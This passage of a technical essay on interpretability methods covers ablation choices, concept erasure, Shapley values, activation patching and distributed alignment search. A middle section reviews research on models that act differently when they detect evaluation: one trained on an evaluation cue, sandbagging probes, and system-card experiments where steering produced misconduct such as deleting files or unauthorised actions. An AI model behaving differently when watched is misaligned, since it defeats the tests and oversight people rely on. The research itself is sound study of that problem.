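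The replacement may also remove too little information. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studies transformers that find a formula to fit a set of data points. Even when the researchers resampled every component, the model still often predicted the sine function where it belonged. So patching a single component could hardly show an effect, even if the model used that component. The researchers recommend checking that a full ablation disrupts the behaviour before testing individual components.

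### Erasing a property

Erasure also replaces the value it removes. The projection in amnesic probing sets the state's value along the probe's direction to zero. This is a zero ablation of one direction, and it can delete other information stored along that direction.

For example, suppose a state is (z + u, u), where z is the property to erase, equal to 1 or −1, and u is unrelated information that averages zero. If z = 1 and u = 3, the state is (4, 3). The average state is (1, 0) when z = 1 and (−1, 0) when z = −1, so the averages differ only in the first coordinate. Projecting that coordinate away leaves (0, 3), which deletes z but also the first copy of u. A more careful edit would remove only z, leaving (3, 3) with both copies of u.

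LEACE makes this more careful edit. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can predict a property better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average state. The reason is that a linear score, averaged over a class, equals the score of the class's average state. Among all edits that multiply the state by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE achieves equal averages with the smallest average squared change:

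**r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)**

Here μ is the average state. W rescales the states so that their directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P picks out the directions that correlate with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The edited states keep the overall average μ.

Mean projection also makes the class averages equal, but with a plain projection, so it would give (0, 3) in the example. Amnesic probing originally used iterative projection. Once this method has removed the main directions, its later classifiers tend to find increasingly arbitrary ones, and projecting these away damages unrelated information.

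The choice between these methods can change the layer at which a property seems to matter most. In BERT, Belrose and colleagues found that 20 rounds of iterative projection removed 360 directions and still left part of speech slightly decodable, while LEACE removed 17 directions. Erasure affected word prediction most at layer 6 with iterative projection and at layer 11 with LEACE.

It can also change whether a property seems to matter at all. In their 2025 rerun of amnesic probing, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested the coarse parts of speech described earlier, a finer set of 45 parts of speech, and grammatical dependency. For the coarse parts of speech, each method did more damage than its random control, and only the size of the effect differed. For the other two properties, the table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words after removal, with its accuracy after removing an equal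 number of random directions in brackets. Accuracy before any removal was 94.12%.

| Property removed | Iterative projection (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 8.74 (4.67) | 79.49 (93.98) | 86.82 (93.71) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60 (4.86) | 65.39 (93.85) | 70.96 (94.01) |

Removing dependency labels or fine-grained part-of-speech tags from BERT's last layer with iterative projection did less damage than removing random directions, so by the standard of amnesic probing the layer uses neither property. Removing them with mean projection or LEACE leads to the opposite conclusion for both.

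The random control probably explains part of this reversal. In the version with hidden words, 738 projections for dependency reduced the number of independent directions in the states by only 425, because many of the projections overlapped. Random directions almost never overlap completely, so an equal number of them removes more of the state. The states had a cosine similarity to the originals of 0.19 after random removal, compared with 0.50 after dependency removal.

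A second check, which doesn't depend on random directions, is to give the removed information back. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the correct dependency labels, word accuracy recovered to 87% after iterative projection and to nearly 97% after either of the other methods. Iterative projection had therefore destroyed something besides dependency information.

Removing coarse part of speech with iterative projection lowered accuracy by 79 points on determiners and 10 points on verbs. With either of the gentler methods, mean projection or LEACE, accuracy still fell by 68 points on determiners but did not fall on verbs. Judging by the percentages, each of these classes seems to have only a few dozen words, so the difference for verbs is weak evidence.

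LEACE leaves nonlinear information in place, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUROC, when the class averages are equal. The same paper describes a successor, SPLINCE, that removes the same linear information while preserving the relation between the state and a task label that the user must choose.

### Optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a principled way to choose the replacement. It distinguishes two ways an ablation can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the input that the model needs. Spoofing inserts either false information, which can make the model name another athlete's sport, for example, or a combination of signals that never occurred in training. A measure of a component's importance should count only the harm from deletion.

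Their solution is to replace the component with the constant that hurts performance least:

**a\* = the constant a that minimises the average loss of the model with the component set to a**

The loss measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the full model's. No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. If the replacement is random, its average loss is an average of the losses of the constant values it might take, which can't be lower than the smallest of those losses.

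In the adding network with k varying evenly from 0 to 9 in the test inputs, the average squared error is 28.5 if we set k to zero, 16.5 if we resample it and 8.25 if we use its mean. The mean is optimal here because the network is linear. But suppose a component holds 1 or −1 and the next step squares it, so the result is always 1. The mean is 0, which no input produces, so using it makes every result wrong. Either 1 or −1 is an optimal constant and gives zero loss, which correctly shows that the sign doesn't matter.

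Li and Janson tested this on the names task in GPT-2 Small. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11% of the effect of zero ablation, 18% of that of resampling and 33% of that of mean ablation. If their argument is right, spoofing causes most of the effect that the usual methods measure.

The choice of ablation also affected how good the published circuit looked. Under the other ablations tested, smaller circuits had a loss 84% to 85% lower than the published circuit's. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better.

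Optimal ablation also gave sharper results for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Li and Janson removed the subject of a sentence, using either noise or a trained constant, and then restored groups of five attention layers at the last token. The best group recovered 20% of the lost probability after noise and 43% after optimal ablation. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 7.0% after noise, which suggests that these middle layers make a modest contribution, but only 1.7% after optimal ablation, which suggests that they contribute almost nothing.

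The method is now an option in MIB, where Mueller and colleagues start from a component's average and adjust it by gradient descent. The best constant depends on the loss and the test inputs, so researchers must choose both. They must also decide whether to use one constant for all token positions or one for each. In X-Proportion, a single constant would destroy the position codes, which separate constants would preserve. Because training selects the constants for good performance, a large set of them might steer the model towards answers that are common in the test set, which would make the removed components look less important than they are.

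### Is there a correct replacement?

Miller and colleagues hold that the choice of replacement is part of the question. A researcher who wants a circuit for the names task to include the mechanism that decides to output a name should use zeros, while one who takes that decision as given should use averages. On this view, the question of which circuit is the true one has no definite answer until the ablation is specified.

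Li and Janson hold that one replacement measures importance better than the rest. The adding network with k fixed at 5 shows how their position differs from that of Miller and colleagues. By Li and Janson's definition, k then carries no information about the input, so zeroing it deletes nothing. The whole shift of 5 in the output is spoofing, because the network computes the sum as though k were 0. For Miller and colleagues, the same shift is a legitimate answer to whether the network relies on k.

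Miller and colleagues are right that the researcher has to decide whether constant information counts, but even after that decision, some replacements are clearly worse than others. Resampling that leaves the sine function intact is a poor test of whether a component helps to predict it, and iterative projection is a poor test of dependency if it also destroys much else. A researcher who wants to count constant information can often find a better replacement than zeros. Drawing k from 0 to 9 detects the constant's contribution and specifies the alternatives to k = 5, whereas it is often unclear what a zero represents in a trained network.

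In some studies, the choice of replacement does not change the conclusions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined circuits for six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For circuits found with one of their two search methods, zeroing the attention heads and MLPs in a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than zeroing those in another task's circuit. Their conclusions still held when they repeated the experiments with averages in place of zeros.

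## Does information count as used if it matters only on inputs outside the test distribution?

Even a well-chosen replacement reveals nothing if the test leaves out the inputs on which the information matters. In the switch network, which outputs X when S = 0 and Z when S = 1, the output is

**(1 − S) × X + S × Z**

Changing Z by some amount changes the output by S times that amount. If S = 0 on every test input (q = 0), changing Z has exactly zero effect for every metric, replacement value and sample size. Yet Z still varies across inputs, a probe can decode it perfectly from the network's internal copy, and the weights still connect that copy to the output. Testing a single input with S = 1 would show that changing Z can change the output.

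### Information that varies and information that doesn't

At q = 0 the switch S also has an unusual status, but for a different reason.

| | Z | S |
|---|---|---|
| Value on the test inputs | 0 or 1 | always 0 |
| Can a probe learn to decode it from the test inputs? | yes | no, because there is only one class |
| Effect of copying the value from another test input | none | none |
| Effect of flipping the value | none | changes the output on half of the inputs |

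Flipping S makes the network output Z instead of X, which changes the output half the time. The network therefore relies on S being 0, much as the adding network relied on k when k was fixed at 5. But S is 0 on every test input, so it doesn't distinguish one from another. Z carries a full bit of information, but it doesn't affect the output when S = 0.

A wider reference distribution would reveal the role of S but not that of Z, because the test inputs already include both values of Z. To reveal the role of Z, a researcher needs either new inputs with S = 1 or an intervention that sets S to 1 inside the network and then changes Z. The intervention works only if the researcher already knows about S.

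### Four descriptions of Z

There are at least four reasonable ways to describe Z at q = 0, and they make different predictions.

| Description | What it predicts | When it is the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | Erasing Z changes no output on inputs like those tested | Explaining recorded outputs, or simplifying a network that will only receive such inputs |
| Used conditionally | Erasing Z has no effect when S = 0 and reduces accuracy to chance when S = 1 | Explaining how the network works, or predicting its behaviour on new inputs |
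| Available for use | A new output layer or a little more training could make the output depend on Z | Judging what a retrained version of the network could do |
| Used by the network, though not on this task | Erasing Z changes the output on some realistic inputs | Deciding whether it is safe to delete Z permanently |

"Not used" and "used conditionally" are compatible as long as each claim specifies the inputs it covers. Shortening "not used on these inputs" to "not used" is a mistake because it implies that the network would do just as well without Z on any input, including untested ones.

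Being "available for use" is too weak to count as a kind of use, because it is also true of unit A in the adding network. Deleting A would never change the existing network's output, whereas deleting Z would cause errors on inputs with S = 1.

The fourth description is hard to refute unless the realistic inputs are specified, because removing almost anything from a trained network will probably change the output on some input. The claim needs a stated set of inputs wider than the test set, such as the requests users are likely to send. In statistics, the question of whether a causal result for one population holds for another is called transportability. When the condition is known, "used conditionally" is the best description because it covers both kinds of input.

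### Two input features that always match

Researchers who study feature attribution, which divides a model's prediction among its input features, have long disagreed about a closely related case. Suppose a model computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. They disagree about whether the model relies on x₂.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this example to compare two versions of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. To calculate it for a prediction, we reveal the input features one at a time, record how much each one changes the expected output, and average over all orders. The conditional version fills in the features not yet revealed using data points that match the revealed ones, while the interventional version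 draws them from the whole dataset.

For the input (1, 1), the expected outputs are:

| Revealed so far | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | ½ |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The versions disagree only when x₂ is revealed alone. Under the conditional version, x₂ = 1 implies that x₁ = 1, so the expected output rises to 1. Under the interventional version, x₁ is still a coin flip. If x₂ is revealed second, it adds nothing in either version. The average over the two orders is

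- **conditional value of x₂** = ½ × (½ + 0) = ¼
- **interventional value of x₂** = ½ × (0 + 0) = 0

The corresponding values for x₁ are ¼ and ½. In both versions the two values add up to ½, the difference between this output and the average output.

Janzing and colleagues argue that only the interventional answer is right. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers entered into the model. The real features may always match, but the entered numbers are separate causes of the output and can be changed separately. The contribution of x₂ is therefore what happens to the output when x₂ is set to a value and x₁ is left alone. Conditioning on x₂ also changes the distribution of x₁, so it credits x₂ with an effect of x₁.

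Three models give identical outputs on all the data because x₁ and x₂ always match there.

| Model | Output at (1, 0) | Conditional values of x₁ and x₂ at (1, 1) | Interventional values of x₁ and x₂ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | ¼ and ¼ | ½ and 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | ¼ and ¼ | 0 and ½ |
| x₁ × x₂ | 0 | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |

Conditional Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs on the data, so they cannot show which feature a model reads. Interventional values can show this, but computing them requires running the model on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0). *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats this as a serious problem for the interventional version. A practical problem with the conditional version is that it requires a model of how the features are related.

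Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, in which the interventional values had much smaller errors. These experiments can't settle the dispute, because the correct contribution of a feature was defined as its weight times the difference between its value and its average, which is exactly the interventional Shapley value for a linear model.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version of Shapley values depends on the purpose. For a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change, they recommend interventional values, which are "true to the model". They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced as many as ten features with their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

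In their other example, a biologist wants to find the genes behind patients' responses to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response caused by 40 of them. They then trained a linear model of a kind that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes, because it also assigned importance to genes that the model didn't use. Chen and colleagues call this being "true to the data". But a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, combined with interventional values, worked about as well. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours.

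Conditional values can credit a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index, which was not an input, got credit because it is correlated with those inputs. They suggest this could help detect a model that depends on a sensitive feature through its correlates, but note that simpler correlation analysis can do the same.

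The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues say that being true to the model is best for most work that aims to explain the model itself, which includes claims about what a network uses. That x₂ predicts the output is a fact about the data, much like the success of a probe. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends interventional values for debugging and discovering mechanisms, and conditional values for predictive importance. It also recommends that every paper state which version it computes.

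When q = 0, the Shapley value of Z is zero in both versions. The two versions agree because X, Z and S are independent, and for an input with S = 0 and Z = 1 the value is q/4. This is above zero whenever some of the data have S = 1, even though Z has no effect on this input, because the calculation includes orders in which Z is revealed before S. The interventional version can combine feature values from the data in new ways, but it can't introduce a value of S that never occurs there.

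### Dormant behavioural changes

Grant and colleagues have a name for a change whose effect depends on inputs or conditions that a test leaves out. Their behavioural null space, the set of changes to an internal state that leave a function ψ unaffected, can be restricted to a set of contexts. If C₁ is the set of contexts in the test and C is a larger set that includes it, the dormant behavioural changes are

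**V(ψ, X, C₁, C) = the changes in N(ψ, X, C₁) that are not in N(ψ, X, C)**

X is a set of internal states, as before. These changes have no effect in any context in C₁ but have an effect in at least one context in C.

In the switch network, adding an amount v to the stored copy of Z changes the output by S × v. If C₁ contains only contexts with S = 0, every v is in its null space. If C also contains contexts with S = 1, its null space contains only v = 0, so every nonzero change to Z is dormant. Adding contexts can remove changes from the null space but never add any, so new contexts can overturn a finding that information has no effect, but not a finding that it has an effect in some context.

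The term is easy to confuse with "dormant subspace", which Makelov and colleagues used in 2023 for directions that do not vary across inputs. Their term would describe S at q = 0, not Z.

Grant and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network that chooses between classes A, B and C. A patch is meant to change the answer from B to A. After the patch, A and B both score 0.25, with ties going to A, and C scores c − 0.5, where the number c depends on the context. When c is below 0.75, the network answers A and the patch appears to work as intended. When c is above 0.75, the network answers C. Without the patch, C scores c − 1 and wins only when c is above 1.25, so between 0.75 and 1.25 the patch makes the network answer C when it otherwise wouldn't. An experimenter whose test contexts all had c below 0.75 would never see this.

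No input produces the patched state in their example, which raises separate problems. But the definition doesn't require unnatural states, and every value of Z in the switch network is natural. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts, but acknowledge that nobody can test every context.

### A language model trained to respond to a cue

Researchers can train a language model to behave differently when a particular cue appears. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model that writes Python type hints (optional labels for the kind of value a variable holds) when it is being evaluated but not when it is deployed. In the first of two training steps, the researchers continued the model's pretraining on documents that described it as acting this way. Adding a steering vector, a fixed direction, to the trained model's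 internal states made it act during evaluation as if it were deployed.

Here, S is the evaluation cue. The cue is absent from all deployment prompts, so a test that swapped internal states between those prompts should find no sign that the model responds to it. A test that also included evaluation prompts would easily find the dependence. The researchers knew which inputs to include because they had trained the dependence into the model, but nobody has a list of such cues for an ordinary model.

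### Representations of being tested

Several groups have looked for a similar dependence in models that were not deliberately trained to have one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, where the model is described as talking to a real user in one prompt and to an AI evaluator in the other. At the best layer, the probe separated real user conversations from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model.

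They then collected 3,000 responses per model to the honesty test and had another language model score each response from 0 to 3 on how much awareness of being tested it showed. At least 93.9% scored 0. The probe's reading on a prompt hardly predicted the response's score. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and for four of the six models it was no better than with random directions.

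These results suggest that the information is decodable but makes little difference to the models' output. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal states of four models towards the evaluation side, the average score rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. Pushing the other way did not reliably lower the score, but nearly all the scores were already zero, so they had little room to fall. For the same reason, if erasing the information failed to lower the score, that would not show that the models don't use it. The increase shows that the direction can affect the output, but some of the pushes were as large as a typical internal state, and the strongest ones made some models produce empty or garbled text.

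Earlier studies of open models also got different answers on different tasks. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), probes detected evaluation prompts reliably, but steering along the probe's direction had almost no effect on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Steering with sparse autoencoder features worked moderately well. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering towards test awareness made models carry out more hypothetical harmful tasks. On harmful tasks with real data, the direction of the effect varied between models, and steering Qwen3 towards unawareness doubled the rate at which it carried them out.

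The most detailed experiment on a commercial model is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025. Anthropic gave the model invented situations with an opportunity for misconduct, such as deleting evidence before an audit. It then repeated the tests while inhibiting one of 14 directions, which means pushing the model's internal states the opposite way at every token position. Ten directions were sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing a conversation.

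| Test set | Responses that mentioned a test, before inhibition | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for misconduct (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the first test set, inhibiting ten random features caused no misconduct, which is evidence against the idea that any strong disturbance would cause it. This control is incomplete because the random features were matched in size to the other features but not to the four directions from contrasting prompts. Anthropic also chose the steering strengths by trial and error to make the effects as visible as possible. In one transcript, the steered model deleted files without the reasoning that usually precedes such an act, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering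 may have impaired the model's reasoning.

If the random control is good enough, the model's behaviour on the first test set depends partly on a representation of being tested. A researcher who had only the financial-crimes prompts and measured only misconduct would have found no such dependence. Anthropic takes that result as a sign that the model's good behaviour does not come only from recognising tests. The financial-crimes prompts may also have activated the representation less, since far fewer of the responses to them mentioned a test.

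A property that barely varies is also hard to study. Nearly all the prompts in the first test set were recognisable as tests, so copying the representation from one prompt to another would probably change little. Inhibiting the representation pushes it towards a value that these prompts seldom produce. To look for an effect without intervening, Anthropic took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, which mentioned tests less often. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. This is weak evidence that the representation also matters in ordinary runs, and Anthropic stresses that it explains little of the variation.

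Anthropic repeated the inhibition experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026. This time the control directions came from pairs of sentences on unrelated subjects, such as a train arriving or leaving. Inhibiting directions related to evaluation moderately increased misaligned behaviour in simulated audits. The increase was mostly in cooperation with users' harmful requests, with little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation.

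Signs of test awareness appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns in Anthropic's audits, but in only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) when Anthropic's staff used it for coding. An inhibition test on the coding transcripts would therefore have had almost nothing to inhibit, and could easily have suggested that the model doesn't use the representation. The comparison does not isolate the effect of being tested, because the audits also involved higher stakes than the coding. Anthropic notes that false suspicions of a test could be more common in high-stakes deployment.

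For later models, there is less evidence on whether the representation affects behaviour. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the internal states of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described transcripts from an early version. In these transcripts, a tool that translates internal states into text indicated that the model was aware of a test without saying so. The model behaved well in some of them and took an unauthorised action in others. These readouts are decoding results, so they don't show whether the awareness contributed to either behaviour.

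In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that outputs from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often included suspicion of being evaluated than those of any other recent Claude model. According to Anthropic, this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict from tests.

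## What does an effect show if the intervention creates a state no input produces?

An intervention can run on ordinary inputs and still put the network into a state that no input produces. This happened in the first test of the adding network. Its units hold A = i + j, B = i + j + k and C = k, so B equals A + C for every input. Patching A with 9 on the input (1, 2, 3) gives the state (9, 6, 3), in which A + C is 12 but B is 6.

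The mismatch did no harm there, because A has an output weight of zero. But suppose we give the network a fourth unit, D, and add it to the output:

- D = max(0, A + C − B)
- output = B + D

D is 0 on every input, so the network still outputs B. If we patch A with 9, however, D becomes 6 and the output rises from 6 to 12. This increase comes from D, which is inactive in normal operation. A network that added i + j to k would also output 12, so the result could be mistaken for confirmation that this network uses the copy of i + j in A.

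Here, more testing would expose the mistake. Patching A with 1 leaves the output at 6, whereas a network that added A to C would output 4. In a large network, the mistake can be much harder to find.

### Mixing two natural states

Grant and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect patching to produce unnatural states. Suppose the natural states of some class fill a disc of radius r. Two of these states, at (r, 0) and (0, r) relative to the centre, lie on the edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other produces (r, r), whose distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 41% further out than the edge. Patching can also produce states outside a region of any other shape, except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates, because only in such a box can each coordinate vary independently of the others.

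Copying the whole state at one token position avoids mixing coordinates within that state, but the copied state and the states at the other positions may still form a combination that no input produces. Only copying every position in a layer removes this problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this gives exactly the same output as running the other input, if the two inputs have the same length. Copying the whole layer therefore can't show where in the layer the information is.

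Grant and colleagues also tested three common interventions in real models: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's approximation of it, and distributed alignment search (explained below). All three produced states that differed from natural states more than natural states differ from each other.

Creating a state no input produces doesn't in itself make the results wrong. A change in the behavioural null space can't affect the output, however unnatural the resulting state is. An unnatural combination also doesn't matter if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate and the patch preserves that sign.

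### A decision that flips through a silent unit

Grant and colleagues constructed a small network to show when an unnatural state does matter. Its input is a state of four numbers, from which it computes three units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

If the units add up to more than zero, the network outputs "class A", and otherwise "class B". Each class has two natural states. The average for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and for class B (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to a class-B state is a common way to try to turn it into a class-A state.

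| State | Values | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ + difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ + difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both answers flip to class A, as the experimenter hoped. But B₁ flips only because of unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural states. Grant and colleagues call such a unit a hidden pathway. The term also covers directions and larger groups of components that are inactive on natural states but affect the output under an intervention. B₂ flips through unit 1, which is also active for A₁. No input produces B₂'s patched state either, but its flip involves no hidden pathway.

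As a check, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states. That mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum is 0, so B₁ no longer flips. They conclude that the original effect came from leaving the natural region. However, the check is too strict because it also cancels the flip of B₂. It moves both states to the average class-A state, which no input produces and which the network assigns to class B.

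### Distributed alignment search

The experimenter chose the direction in this example by averaging. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns the direction that best produces a predicted effect. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it for information that is spread over many units. For a single direction v of length 1, it works as follows:

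1. Propose an algorithm that the network might follow, with a variable such as "which name comes first".
2. Take two inputs, a base and a source, and work out what the algorithm would answer on the base if the variable had its value from the source.
3. Run the network on both inputs. In the base run, replace only the part of the state that lies along v: **h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v**
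4. Adjust v, but not the network's weights, to make the predicted answer more likely. Repeat over many pairs.
5. Test v on new pairs. The share with the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that answers "true" only if two input bits are both 1. It computes h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Suppose we want to change the first bit of (0, 1) to 1. Copying h₁ from (1, 1) gives the state (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Patching along the learned direction (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the answer becomes "true". The input (1, 1) normally produces this second state, but no input produces the state created by copying h₁ alone.

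Nothing in step 4 guarantees this. Unlike a probe, which is trained on labels, DAS is trained on the effect of its own intervention, so it favours any direction that produces the right answer, including one that works through a hidden pathway. A good score is even less informative when the map from states to variables is more flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm.

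### An idle part and a dormant part

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how even a single direction can mislead. Their smallest example copies its input x to its output through three units:

- h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
- output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Unit h₁ varies but has no effect on the output, so it is idle. Unit h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only h₃ carries x to the output. The table shows what happens when we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from x = 5.

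| What is patched | Change to (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₃ | (0, 0, 4) | 5 |
| the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 2, 0) | 5 |
| the direction (−1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, −2, 0) | −3 |
| the whole state | (4, 0, 4) | 5 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 works exactly as well as patching h₃. The two inputs differ along this direction only because of h₁, but the patch spreads that difference over h₁ and h₂, and h₂ affects the output. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would not change the output.

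Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the names task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 detect the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 and 10 use this to select the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but earlier work had found that it contributes little. It maps 3,072 hidden units to only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden state have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction on this hidden state and another on the residual stream, the running sum to which every component adds its result.

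| What is patched | MLP: drop in logit difference (%) | MLP: answers flipped (%) | Residual stream: drop in logit difference (%) | Residual stream: answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8 | 0.0 | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| DAS direction | 46.7 | 4.2 | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| DAS direction without its idle part | 13.5 | 0.2 | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Idle part alone | 0 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 0.4 |

A drop above 100% means that the average preference has switched to the other name. Each direction in the residual stream is read by at least one later component, so "idle" there means only that the three main heads that copy the name do not read that direction.

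Patching along the MLP direction reduces the model's preference for the right name by almost half, but most of the effect disappears without the idle part. Patching the entire MLP state slightly increases that preference. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction only appears to show where GPT-2 represents name position. They don't see the same problem with the residual-stream direction, which works almost as well without its idle part.

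They acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two real signals about name position that normally cancel. They think this is unlikely because they found such a direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They argue that nearly every MLP between two communicating components should contain one, and that it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task.

### Is it an illusion?

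Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how a network represents information. They begin by testing h₃ in the small network by removing its idle part. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of an idle part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect. The one direction that everyone agrees is genuine therefore fails the test.

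h₃ keeps 20% of its effect only if we don't stretch the remainder to length 1. If we do, as patching along a direction normally requires, h₃ keeps its full effect. Wu and colleagues expected stretching to strengthen their case, and in one sense it does, because it raises the effect that (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps from 40% to 100%. We can't identify the misleading direction in this network with either version of the test. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

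Wu and colleagues also point out that the small network can be described using the two diagonal directions in the table as coordinates instead of h₁ and h₂. In this description, the network computes x − x + x. It has three active routes, including the "illusory" direction, and two of the three cancel. Both descriptions give the same output for every input. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network, but argue that in a real model, a description that removes the problem would have to mix the activations of different components, such as MLPs and the residual stream.

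In the rest of their reply, Wu and colleagues question the experiments. They think a patch that flips only 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these prompts right. They also warn that the logit difference can drop a lot when the probabilities barely change. For example, moving the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference. That is true, but GPT-2 is usually far more confident than this. At its average logit difference of 3.5, a drop of 46.7% reduces the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues are right that this is a substantial effect for one component.

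The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Training may have fitted each direction only to produce the other answer in its pair, so its success is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts in general.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the residual-stream direction flipped about 70% of answers and the MLP direction 4%, so both groups conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. They still disagree about how to describe a direction that has an effect when the component containing it has none. The direction's effect shows that the MLP can change the answer. But patching the whole MLP copies everything in it that normally differs between the two prompts, and this doesn't push the answer towards the other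 name. The MLP's total contribution therefore doesn't explain the model's choice, whether it contains two cancelling signals or none.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

A DAS direction often has a larger effect than the whole state that contains it, and the MLP direction is an extreme case. In the residual stream, the DAS direction had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state. On CausalGym, a public benchmark, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole state.

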